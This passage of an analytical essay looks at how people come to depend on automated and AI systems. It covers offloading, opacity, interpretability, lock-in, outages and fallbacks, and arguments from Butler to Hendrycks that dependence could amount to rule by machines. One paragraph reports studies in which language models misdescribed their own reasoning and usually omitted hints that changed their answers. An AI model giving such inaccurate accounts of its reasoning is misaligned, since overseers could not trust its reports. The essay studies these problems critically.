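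But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 earlier, and busier doctors may look less carefully. In the later examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also a lower rate than in the earlier period without it. Loss of skill does not easily explain that, since the system was there to help. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain at least part of both falls. The study justifies a randomised experiment, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

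### What people gain by storing information elsewhere

Despite these losses, forgetting can be useful. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for using an object or a physical action to reduce the mental work in a task. Risko and Gilbert (2016) reviewed the research in *Cognitive Offloading*, including examples as simple as tilting one's head to read a sideways page. Setting a phone reminder is also offloading, because it lets a person think about other things instead of keeping an appointment in mind all day.

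Storm and Stone (2015) demonstrated this benefit in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*. People studied a list of words in one computer file, then a second list in another. On some trials, they saved the first file before studying the second. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first, apparently because they no longer had to keep the first list in mind. Saving information can therefore help people learn what comes next, even though it makes them forget what they saved, as in Sparrow's experiment.

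The benefit disappeared when the first list was very short, because saving it freed little mental capacity. It also disappeared when saving was unreliable, because people who have reason to fear losing a file keep trying to remember it, which frees none. The argument for offloading therefore holds only if people trust the tool to be available when they need it, and are right to. If they trust a tool that then fails, they have neither the information nor any memory of it.

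How safe that assumption is depends on the tool. A route app can fail in a tunnel or when the phone's battery runs out, but in most cities the user loses only a few minutes and has to ask for directions. Dahmani and Bohbot mention a more dangerous case, that of Inuit travellers in northern Canada, who have traditionally navigated by the wind, the stars and the shape of snowdrifts. GPS can give them the most direct route even if it is unsafe, and if the device breaks down, someone who relied on it too heavily can die.

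People also have to choose sensibly what to offload. Risko and Gilbert argue that they decide partly based on how good they think they are at the task, and can be wrong. The older drivers with a low opinion of their sense of direction may have used GPS more than they needed to. But Topete and colleagues found that people said they used GPS less in places they knew, and most often for travel times and traffic. Even a driver with a good sense of direction wouldn't know about an accident five miles ahead, so in that case the app provides information without replacing a skill.

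How people use the mental capacity that automation frees also matters. The pilots in the simulator study could plan ahead while the automation flew the aircraft, but some of them thought about other things.

### Can a tool be part of the mind?

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Inga, who wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to go too. He writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address there and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, a person who stores information in a reliable tool may not have lost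 it at all.

Clark and Chalmers limited their claim to objects that people rely on as Otto relies on his notebook. He always has it with him and almost always consults it when it is relevant before acting. He can find the information easily and trusts it automatically. Each entry is there because he accepted it in the past, although they were less sure that this condition is necessary.

A list of phone numbers that a person typed in herself meets these conditions about as well as Otto's notebook. A route app might meet the first three for someone who never drives without it, but she has never accepted most of what it contains. A search engine meets the conditions less well still, because it gives her new claims written by other people, and the answer may have changed since she last asked. If the last condition is necessary, she doesn't already know what a search engine could tell her, and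 the people in the experiments by Fisher and colleagues were plainly mistaken when they rated their knowledge so highly.

Other philosophers reject the argument altogether. Adams and Aizawa, for example, hold that a tool can help a person think without being part of her thinking, however closely she works with it. The dispute matters less for dependence than it might seem. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto loses nothing by writing things down as long as he has the notebook. But if somebody takes it, he loses part of his memory, which is worse than losing a possession. Their view therefore makes it more important that the tool stays available.

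It also matters who can change the tool. Only Otto writes in his notebook, so he has good reason to trust it. The maker of a route app can update how the app weighs tolls or hills, and a driver who has stopped comparing routes would probably not notice.

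## Systems that no one fully understands

A driver who does not know how her route app weighs tolls could in principle ask an engineer at the company. With some systems, however, even the engineer could not explain a particular output. Even if every engineer fully understood her own product, perhaps no one would understand how thousands of these products affect one another.

### What users think they know

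Most people know less about how everyday devices work than they suppose. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

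After the explanations, the ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating beforehand was higher than about 69% of the later ratings. The fall was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain all of it. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people. Education does not reliably prevent the illusion, since graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field.

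*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Some of the fall in subjective understanding may therefore come from people realising what the question meant. Knowing how to operate a device is usually enough, but the confusion matters when safe use depends on the mechanism. A Ford owner can know how to switch BlueCruise on without knowing about its 65 mph limit for stationary vehicles. This gap in knowledge is fairly easy to fix, because Ford's engineers knew about the limit and could have put it in the manual.

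### Outputs that experts cannot trace

A system is opaque when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons a person can follow. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016). A company may keep its methods secret, the person looking at the code may lack the training to read it, or the system may have learned from data on such a scale that reading the code hardly helps. Courts can order companies to disclose their methods and schools can teach programming, but neither would explain what a system has learned from its data.

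Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity more exactly. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is "essentially" opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. On this definition, a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which scientists often write the equations themselves, so a process can be opaque without machine learning if it has a huge number of very fast steps.

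If a language model performs 100 billion multiplications to produce one fragment of a word, a person checking one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 3,200 years to check that fragment, and would still not know why the model produced it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the water's turbulence or temperature in it.

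Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from human limitations. If he is right, better-trained and more patient people could not remove it.

*Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) gives an example from image search. Google once labelled pictures with the help of people playing an online guessing game, and those players could have explained why they called a picture a cat. Google later developed Inception, a learned system that made the game unnecessary. Google's engineers know how they built Inception, but not how it gets a particular picture right. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every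 angle.

Such pictures rarely arise by chance, because the students had to search for the right changes. But the experiment shows that a system can be very accurate on ordinary photos without using the features a person would use, so it can make mistakes that nobody would expect.

### Connected systems that nobody grasps as a whole

In his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis argued that people now relate to their technology much as they once related to nature. He describes machines and institutions so interwoven that nobody can understand them by taking them apart. In his view, people no longer master these systems but bargain with them and guide them roughly towards their goals. He gives the example of software that generates designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. The human designer can adjust settings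 or choose among the results, which Hillis calls "input without control". Some early walking machines evolved on a computer exploited a rounding error in its arithmetic that the programmers did not know existed.

In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman says that even the engineers at Apple or Toyota don't perfectly understand the software in a phone or a car. He thinks such technology behaves more like the natural world than like a mathematical model.

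Arbesman's example from trading is a day in July 2015 when the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, United Airlines grounded its flights, and *The Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. According to UCLA's *The Rise of the Kluges* (2023), a review of his book, Arbesman considered these failures an early warning and not a coincidence. But there is little evidence that the failures were related. United blamed a router and the exchange blamed a software update, and both were working again the same day. Traders could still buy and sell the same shares on other exchanges during the halt. The failures show that important systems are fragile, but engineers understood each fault well enough to fix it within hours.

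The San Francisco power cut is a better example. PG&E's staff understood the substation, Waymo's engineers understood the cars, and the dispatchers understood emergency calls. Each step is easy to follow in hindsight, but nobody seems to have foreseen that a substation fire could leave dispatchers on hold with Waymo's hotline.

Engineers usually manage large systems by dividing them into parts that connect in agreed ways. A mechanic can replace a car's radar without understanding the rest of the car, provided the new unit sends the same signals. This approach fails when systems affect one another through connections that nobody designed, as in the 2010 crash, when programs responded to prices and volumes that other programs had produced. Cities and economies have always had such connections, so the condition Hillis and Arbesman describe is partly an old one, but computers have made the connections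 more numerous and their effects faster.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, calls the growing stock of answers that work without an explanation "intellectual debt". He adapted the term from technical debt, which engineers build up when they make quick fixes that leave a system harder to understand and change later. Intellectual debt can be worth taking on. According to the leaflet for modafinil, nobody knows how the drug keeps people awake, but few patients who need it would refuse it for that reason.

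One of Zittrain's worries is that a system nobody can explain may fail on unusual inputs, as with the guacamole. Another is that errors can arise between systems. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that an ordinary second-hand book about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting their prices by rule. Each day, seller A charged 99.83% of seller B's price, and seller B charged 127.059% of seller A's. Every round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

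0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Each rule made sense on its own. Seller A wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Seller B probably had no copy, and charged enough to buy one from seller A and still make a profit. Neither rule involved machine learning, and Eisen worked them out from a few days' prices. That would have been much harder if the sellers had used learning programs that kept changing their behaviour.

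Testing each seller's program separately would not have revealed the problem, and testing combinations soon becomes impractical. Ten programs can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. Zittrain makes the same point about medicines, whose harmful interactions often become known only after patients start taking them.

Zittrain also worries about who will look for the missing explanations. Companies own much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, while university researchers who would like to explain those answers cannot see the systems. He proposes a "balance sheet" of places where society relies on unexplained answers, and companies would deposit widely used data and algorithms for researchers to study. This would help most with interactions between systems, because people cannot test a combination they do not know exists. Zittrain shows that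 the danger is real, but he does not estimate how often such interactions cause serious harm.

### Why acting without understanding can be reasonable

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by extending the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper carries the one without considering why that works, and so can think about what the total is for. Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. On this view, a driver who insisted on understanding her brakes before every trip would waste attention she needs for the road.

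Whitehead was writing about mathematical symbols, whose rules somebody can prove. The philosopher John Hardwig made a more general argument in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), using a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the others had arrived at a particular number in it. If knowledge required each person to check all the evidence, nobody would know the paper's result, although the group had far better evidence than one physicist could have gathered. Hardwig concluded that deferring to an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, because a layperson's reasoning is likely to be worse.

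In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) writes that people's everyday explanations are shallow, but that people make up for this with an ability to judge and rely on what others know.

Humphreys contrasts physics, where Hardwig's reader will eventually find someone who can justify each number if she asks enough physicists, with learned systems, where no such person may exist. Yet somebody can still have good reasons to believe that a learned system is reliable, even if nobody can explain a single output. A doctor can trust a thermometer because someone has checked it against others, whether or not she knows the physics. Hardwig's argument therefore still applies if the tests are good and outsiders can examine them. Waymo's published crash data partly meet that condition, but the industry does not disclose how often its cars need remote help.

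Medicine provides the best practical evidence for this reply. Aspirin dates from 1897, and people took it for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main action in 1971, though Zittrain gives the date of the explanation as 1995. A clinical trial can show whether a drug helps by comparing people who take it with people who don't, even if no one knows how the drug works.

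Tests of this kind can also miss rare harms for a long time. Researchers did not link aspirin in children with flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, until around 1980, some 80 years after the drug went on sale. They again did not know the mechanism, but they found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who did not, and after the warnings, cases in the United States fell from several hundred a year to a few dozen.

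Software is harder to test than medicine in some ways and easier in others. Evidence about aspirin accumulates because the chemical stays the same, whereas a company may update a car's software every few weeks. Traders also change their behaviour in response to a trading program, which can make last year's results misleading. But a car company can run a new version through thousands of recorded situations overnight, which a drug company cannot do with patients.

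Complete understanding is too high a standard. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that even scientific explanations are always incomplete.

### Looking inside neural networks

Many learned systems are neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each calculation affects the next. Researchers can read every weight, but they have difficulty finding out what the weights do together.

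A common way to explain an image system's result is to make a heat map of the pixels that most affected it. A heat map might show that a car's software identified a pedestrian mainly from her legs. In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Some methods produced nearly the same map afterward, so their maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned, and a plausible one could give people a false sense that they understood the network.

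Researchers studying language models have gone further by splitting a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, called features, many of which match a recognisable idea. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the network's internal activity and saw the effect they had predicted.

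Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how features in a language model combine to produce an answer. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, it captured just part of the calculation, and analyzing a short prompt could take hours.

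The same study showed why asking a model how it reached an answer is not enough to find out. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total on one path and working out the last digit on another. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers inserted hints into questions. When a hint changed one Claude model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

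Partial inspection can still be useful. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, such as whether a request is harmful. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests better than a method based on features, and it gave that method less priority. A probe can flag a problem, but it does not explain how the network will use the information.

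By 2026, researchers could identify many of the ideas represented in a large network, trace some short calculations, and test their explanations by intervening in the network. They could not fully explain how a network produced an ordinary long answer, or show by inspection that it would never behave in some dangerous way. Most of this work concerns language models and image classifiers, and much less has been published about the networks in commercial cars and trading programs.

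Designers can sometimes avoid opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that for high-stakes decisions based on well-organised data, a model simple enough to read is often as accurate as an opaque one. A rule for choosing a portfolio from a client's age, income and savings could probably be that simple, but recognising a cyclist in camera images is much harder to do with readable rules.

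### What people need understanding for

Whether a lack of understanding weakens control depends on what people need to do with the system. The table lists four such tasks and how far testing alone can help with each.

| Task | What testing can supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what the system will do | Failure rates in conditions like those of the test | Behaviour in new conditions or unforeseen combinations |
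| Correcting a bad output | Limits at which to sound an alarm or stop the system | Whether a particular output within the limits is wrong |
| Repairing the system | Whether a change removed the fault in the cases tried | The cause, and so whether the fault will return elsewhere |
| Rebuilding the system | Whether the new version performs like the old one | How to make it, and what other systems need from it |

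Testing is most useful for prediction, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Suppose a driverless car passes 3,000 sets of roadworks without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, since a car with that rate would complete such a run about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a fleet that passed roadworks 10,000 times a week would make about ten mistakes a week. This calculation also assumes that the test sites resemble the ones the fleet will meet. An explanation can help engineers identify which new conditions are likely to cause trouble and test for those.

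People can often correct a system's output without understanding what caused it. A driver can brake for a stopped car without knowing why the software missed it. But she needs some independent way to know what the right output would be, which she has if she looks at the road. A saver has much less to go on, because even a sound portfolio can lose money for years. Even if testing showed that an adviser's software is wrong for 2% of clients, the saver might not know whether she is one of them.

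Repairing a system depends more on understanding it. Engineers can change a learned system, test it again and keep the change if the fault disappears, but they may have fixed only the cases they tested. Waymo's software update for freeway construction zones, for example, did not solve the problem, and the public record does not show why. Even with conventional software, people may not find the explanation in time. Knight Capital's staff could have traced the fault in their program, but they guessed wrongly under pressure.

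A company can rebuild a learned system without knowing how it reaches its answers, provided it still has the data, the training program and staff who can use them. It is often harder to know what else relies on the old version. Zittrain describes how a routine software change at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. Staff needed days to find the fault, reconstruct damaged records and reprocess the transactions in the right order. The problem involved old systems that had become too entangled to change safely, rather than machine learning.

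When users do not know what a company's engineers know, the company gains power over them, because it can set the system's aim and limits without their noticing. Zittrain points out, for example, that designers of driverless cars can decide in advance whom to put at risk in an emergency, a choice that drivers used to make. When the engineers cannot explain an output either, the company also has less control, although it can still test, limit or withdraw the system. When harm comes from the interaction of many companies' systems, each company may be able to stop its own system without any of them being able to correct the combined effect.

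## Why reliance is hard to withdraw

A company that can switch off its own system may still keep it running because the company or its customers can no longer manage without it. The sociologist Emerson (1962) explained in *Power-Dependence Relations* how such dependence affects the relationship between two sides.

### Who gains power from dependence

According to Emerson, a person's dependence on someone else rises with how much she wants what the other provides, and falls with how easily she can get it elsewhere. For example, a job offer in a distant city reduces a worker's dependence on her employer less than an offer across the street would. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one side could overcome in the other. He held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

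Suppose a courier firm uses a routing service that is worth $1,000 a month more to it than the next best way of planning its rounds. The provider could raise the price by almost $1,000 a month before the firm would be better off leaving. If a rival offers a service worth only $200 a month less to the firm, the provider can raise the price by no more than about $200 a month, even though its own service has not changed.

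The provider has this power, but the routing software does not. Emerson's theory is about people and groups, and he noted that power becomes visible only when one side demands something that the other resists. The software makes no demands and would gain nothing from a higher price. Its failure would hurt the firm, but the firm cannot prevent a failure by giving in to the software. Adapting to something does not by itself give that thing power in Emerson's sense. Businesses rewrite their websites to rise in Google's ranking, much as farmers adapt to the weather. Unlike the weather, however, the ranking was designed by a company that can change it to suit itself.

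Dependence is usually mutual. Google pays to be the default search engine on iPhones because Apple could send those searches elsewhere. A single user has no such influence, because her leaving would barely affect Google.

Emerson described four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker side can want what the stronger side provides less or find other sources of it, and the stronger side can come to value the relationship more or lose its own alternatives. This last change can happen when the weaker side acts as a group. Waymo can do without any one passenger, for example, but it cannot operate in California without the state's permission. Minding the stronger side's demands less does not make the weaker side less dependent. A user who no longer cares what a search company records about her may feel better off, but the company can still ask for more.

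### How dependence grows while the system stays the same

Suppose life with a system is worth 10 a year to its users, on an arbitrary scale, and the best life they could lead without it is worth 8. If disuse reduces the value of that alternative by 5% a year, the yearly cost of withdrawal after *t* years is

10 − 8 × 0.95ᵗ

| Years of use | Value with the system | Value without it | Yearly cost of withdrawal |
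|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Dependence grows in this example only because the alternative gets worse. If the alternative got 1% worse each year, the loss from withdrawing the system after ten years would be 2.8. If it improved by 1% a year, as a rival search engine might, the loss would fall to about 1.2. People who had to manage without the system would also start to rebuild the alternative, so the loss would probably not stay at 5.2.

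The example helps to explain an apparent contradiction in research on GPS, the US satellite navigation system. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought the US economy $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. The study also found that without GPS, people would have kept improving other technologies, such as the ground-based radio system Loran. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, thought this was hard to reconcile with the finding that a long outage would damage the economy. But both findings can be true. In the example, the system is worth only 2 a year more than a maintained alternative, but losing it after the alternative has been neglected for ten years causes a loss of 5.2.

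The example also assumes that people hand over the task completely from the start. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) modelled people who delegate more when the AI appears to outperform them. In the model, practice raises a person's skill and delegation lowers it. Her skill settles at one level if she always delegates the same share of her tasks, but if she adjusts the share according to her results, she ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything.

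In the paper's default settings, the AI has a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a person starts with the same skill. If she delegates more than a third of her tasks, she loses more skill than she gains from practice, so the AI soon does better and she delegates more. If she delegates less than a third, her skill grows, so she soon outperforms the AI and delegates less. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points from which she ends up unskilled. It can also make delegation look successful for longer, because results may improve at first even if they end up worse than they would have been without AI. Huang and Vishnoi meant the model to show this general pattern, not to predict how fast real people lose skill.

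In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimated rates of forgetting for a similar model at 0.2% a month for airline pilots and 1% a month for people who navigate by GPS. If people delegate everything, that is roughly 2% and 11% a year, so the 5% in the example is not outlandish. But each rate comes from a single estimate of decline. The GPS rate is based on a 30% loss of ability inferred from a correlation among 13 drivers, and the pilot rate depends on the assumption that pilots who failed a test would once have passed it.

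Their model also makes dependence almost irreversible, because it assumes that people with hardly any skill learn extremely slowly. This may be true of a society that has lost its teachers along with its skills. It fits individuals less well, since they can take lessons, and every skilled pilot started as a beginner.

### Other reasons alternatives disappear

After automating a task, an organisation usually stops paying for the equipment and staff that did it before. Stock exchanges, for instance, no longer have crowds of human traders, and one broker could not bring them back by practising manual trading.

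People also adapt their surroundings to a system. Port staff might remember how to track containers without satellite navigation, but ships and lorries now arrive on schedules that depend on the faster method. According to GeoConnexion, a 2017 British study concluded that losing satellite navigation would severely disrupt all the country's ports for as long as the outage lasted. London Economics (2023), the consultancy behind the study, later wrote that people had come to rely on the signals over decades because they assumed the signals would always be available.

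Competition can make it too costly for one firm to give up automation, even if all the firms could afford to do so together. Suppose delivery firms charge $100 for a job that costs them $95. Automation cuts the cost to $85, and competition then brings the price down to $90. A firm that goes back to the old method now loses $5 on every job instead of making $5. If all the firms went back together, the price could return to $100 and the old method would be profitable again, but customers would pay $10 more per job.

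Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take this argument much further. They expect firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions to fall behind firms that allow it. Once AI determines how fast decisions are made, everyone needs more of it to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Eventually, they argue, switching off the AI could be as harmful as switching off the power grid, because people's livelihoods would depend on AI. This can happen without anyone intending it, since each decision to rely on AI saves somebody time or money.

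The argument is persuasive about a firm acting alone, if AI does make better business decisions. That is not yet clear in finance, where many firms have kept advanced AI out of core trading partly because they find it unpredictable. Governments can also restrict all competitors at once. Market-wide trading halts, for example, apply to every US stock exchange, so no exchange loses business to one that stays open. No authority can restrict rival countries in this way, so the argument is stronger for armed forces, which Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss.

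*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the economic theory of technological lock-in to people's ability to check AI's work. Delegation helps at first because people get the same results with less effort. Beyond some level of adoption, errors spread and fewer people can catch them. A person who then gives up AI has to do all her own checking, and she cannot restore anyone else's ability to check. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such a loss of ability "enfeeblement" and class it among the risks that can arise even if no AI system behaves badly.

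An organisation may have the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to the off switch, but no workable alternative. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that what matters is whether people can reverse delegation in practice. They say dependence does not always prevent this, because independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise, and tested changeover plans can make stopping easier. Their paper is conceptual, but real outages provide some evidence.

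### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that protects organisations' computers from attack, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. The cause was a programming error, not AI. CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes, but it had already affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of Windows devices, as Doan and Day (2024) point out in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations.

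Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on US hospitals by repeatedly checking from outside whether their internet services responded. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans. The method could not show whether staff worked around the problem or whether any patient came to harm.

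Delta, the worst-affected airline, took until the following Thursday to return to normal, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies at $5.4 billion, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

By that Thursday, more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were working again. The recovery was quick for such a large failure, but it restored the same software. The outage shows how people cope for hours or days while they wait for a system to come back. It is much weaker evidence of how they would cope if they had to give the system up for good.

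### Losing satellite navigation

No large economy that relies on satellite navigation has gone without it for days, so economists have had to estimate what losing it would cost. In 2023 the UK government published estimates of £1.4 billion for a 24-hour outage and £7.6 billion for a seven-day one. The last six days would cost an average of about £1.03 billion each, which suggests that people would adapt only a little in the first week.

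RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* puts the US loss from a GPS outage at $1 billion a day, possibly more in the planting season, when farmers rely on GPS. The effects would depend on how quickly each industry could return to older technology. The British figure is slightly higher than the American, although the US economy is several times larger, so the two studies must measure very different things. About two-thirds of the loss estimated in the 2017 British study was lost benefits to users rather than lost economic output. These estimates are at best a rough guide to the scale of dependence.

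### What a fallback costs

RTI found that the loss from a long GPS outage would far exceed the cost of building backups. But a backup costs money even if no outage happens, so whether it is worth building also depends on how likely an outage is. RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) quotes figures from the 2017 British study. Reviving eLoran, an improved form of Loran, would cost about £50 million over 15 years, or £3.3 million a year, and a five-day outage would cost £5.2 billion. By a rough calculation, if eLoran prevented a tenth of that loss, it would be worth having if the yearly chance of such an outage was above about 1 in 160 (£3.3 million / £520 million).

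Equipment bought for another purpose can sometimes serve as a fallback. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe how the CrowdStrike update affected ECU Health, the North Carolina hospital group where they work. The update caused 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Most devices recovered after a restart, but staff had to repair 729 by hand. Nurses could still give medication when nearby computers were down, because the group had recently issued phones to clinical staff and many of the phones still worked. Spare Windows computers running Falcon might have crashed too.

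ECU Health also had an emergency plan that staff had practised, and it recovered most devices within 24 hours. It was lucky that the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the servers that provide patients' records.

People also need practice to keep their skills. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, but it doesn't require a set amount. In simulations by Park and colleagues, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more ability than the baseline, but nobody has confirmed that figure in an experiment with people. What pilots practise probably matters too. In the simulator study of airline pilots, skill at the controls had lasted better than the ability to keep track of the aircraft's position. Flying by hand with the map display on may therefore mainly exercise skill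 at the controls, which needs practice less.

Practice takes time that people could spend on other work. Suppose that in the earlier example, enough practice to keep the alternative at 8 means losing 0.2 a year. After ten years, a year without the system would mean losing 2 instead of 5.2. From then on, the practice would be worthwhile if the chance of such a year was above 1 in 16 (0.2 / 3.2). But if only one firm practised, it would have higher costs than its rivals in every year without an outage, which is a reason for regulators to require all firms to practise.

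## Whether dependence amounts to rule by machines

Backups and practice make it easier to do without a system. If nobody pays for them, people may one day be unable to do without it, and writers have argued since the 19th century that the machines would then be in charge. Others hold that the owners of the machines are in charge, or that ordinary laws and institutions still are. A newer view is that people are still in control but lose some influence each time a machine replaces them.

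### Rule by drift

*Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Samuel Butler's letter to a New Zealand newspaper, treated machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler wrote that small watches had developed from bulky clocks much as species change, except that usefulness to people replaced natural selection. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they might even be better off, since the machines would have good reason to treat them kindly. He proposed that people immediately destroy every machine, and wrote that if anyone called this impossible, that would prove human servitude had already begun.

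Butler's letter is partly a joke, but in its last step he assumes that people serve whatever they cannot get rid of, an idea that later writers took seriously. He admitted that machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, so by the same assumption machines would serve people too. The assumption would also make people servants of wheat, because billions would starve without farming, but hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

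E. M. Forster imagined this servitude in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live underground, each alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. Few object when the respirators that let them visit the surface are abolished. When the music and the bathwater get worse, they complain for a while and then get used to it. Each worker knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. A Central Committee announces each change but is only giving in to pressures whose origin nobody knows. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks down too, and civilisation collapses.

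Forster's story shows how a society could become helpless without anyone planning it. The story may make this look easier than it is, because almost everyone in it accepts each loss and the few who resist are not organised.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, defended Butler's warning on other grounds. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people could always step in because a machine could do only what its makers had put into it. He replied that checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He was more worried about speed, because people may understand what a machine is doing too late to prevent harm, even if they can eventually understand all of it.

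To stop a machine, a person needs to know when to do it as well as how. Wiener compared not knowing when to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot sense his position, so he cannot stand. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their program at any time but did not know that they should.

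Wiener shows that people can lose control of a machine for a time, but this does not mean that the machine controls them. People can also prepare for their slowness by setting limits in advance, as regulators do with trading halts. Wiener advised making quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want.

The most explicit version of the argument came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by him in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

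Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running might be too complex for people to make. Turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", so the machines would be in effective control without having seized power or been deliberately given it.

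Joy found the passage reprinted in an earlier book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The singularity is near* (2005), Kurzweil claimed that the economy would already stop functioning if all its AI systems stopped. Recent outages make this easy to believe, but it is a claim about dependence, and it would be equally true of electricity.

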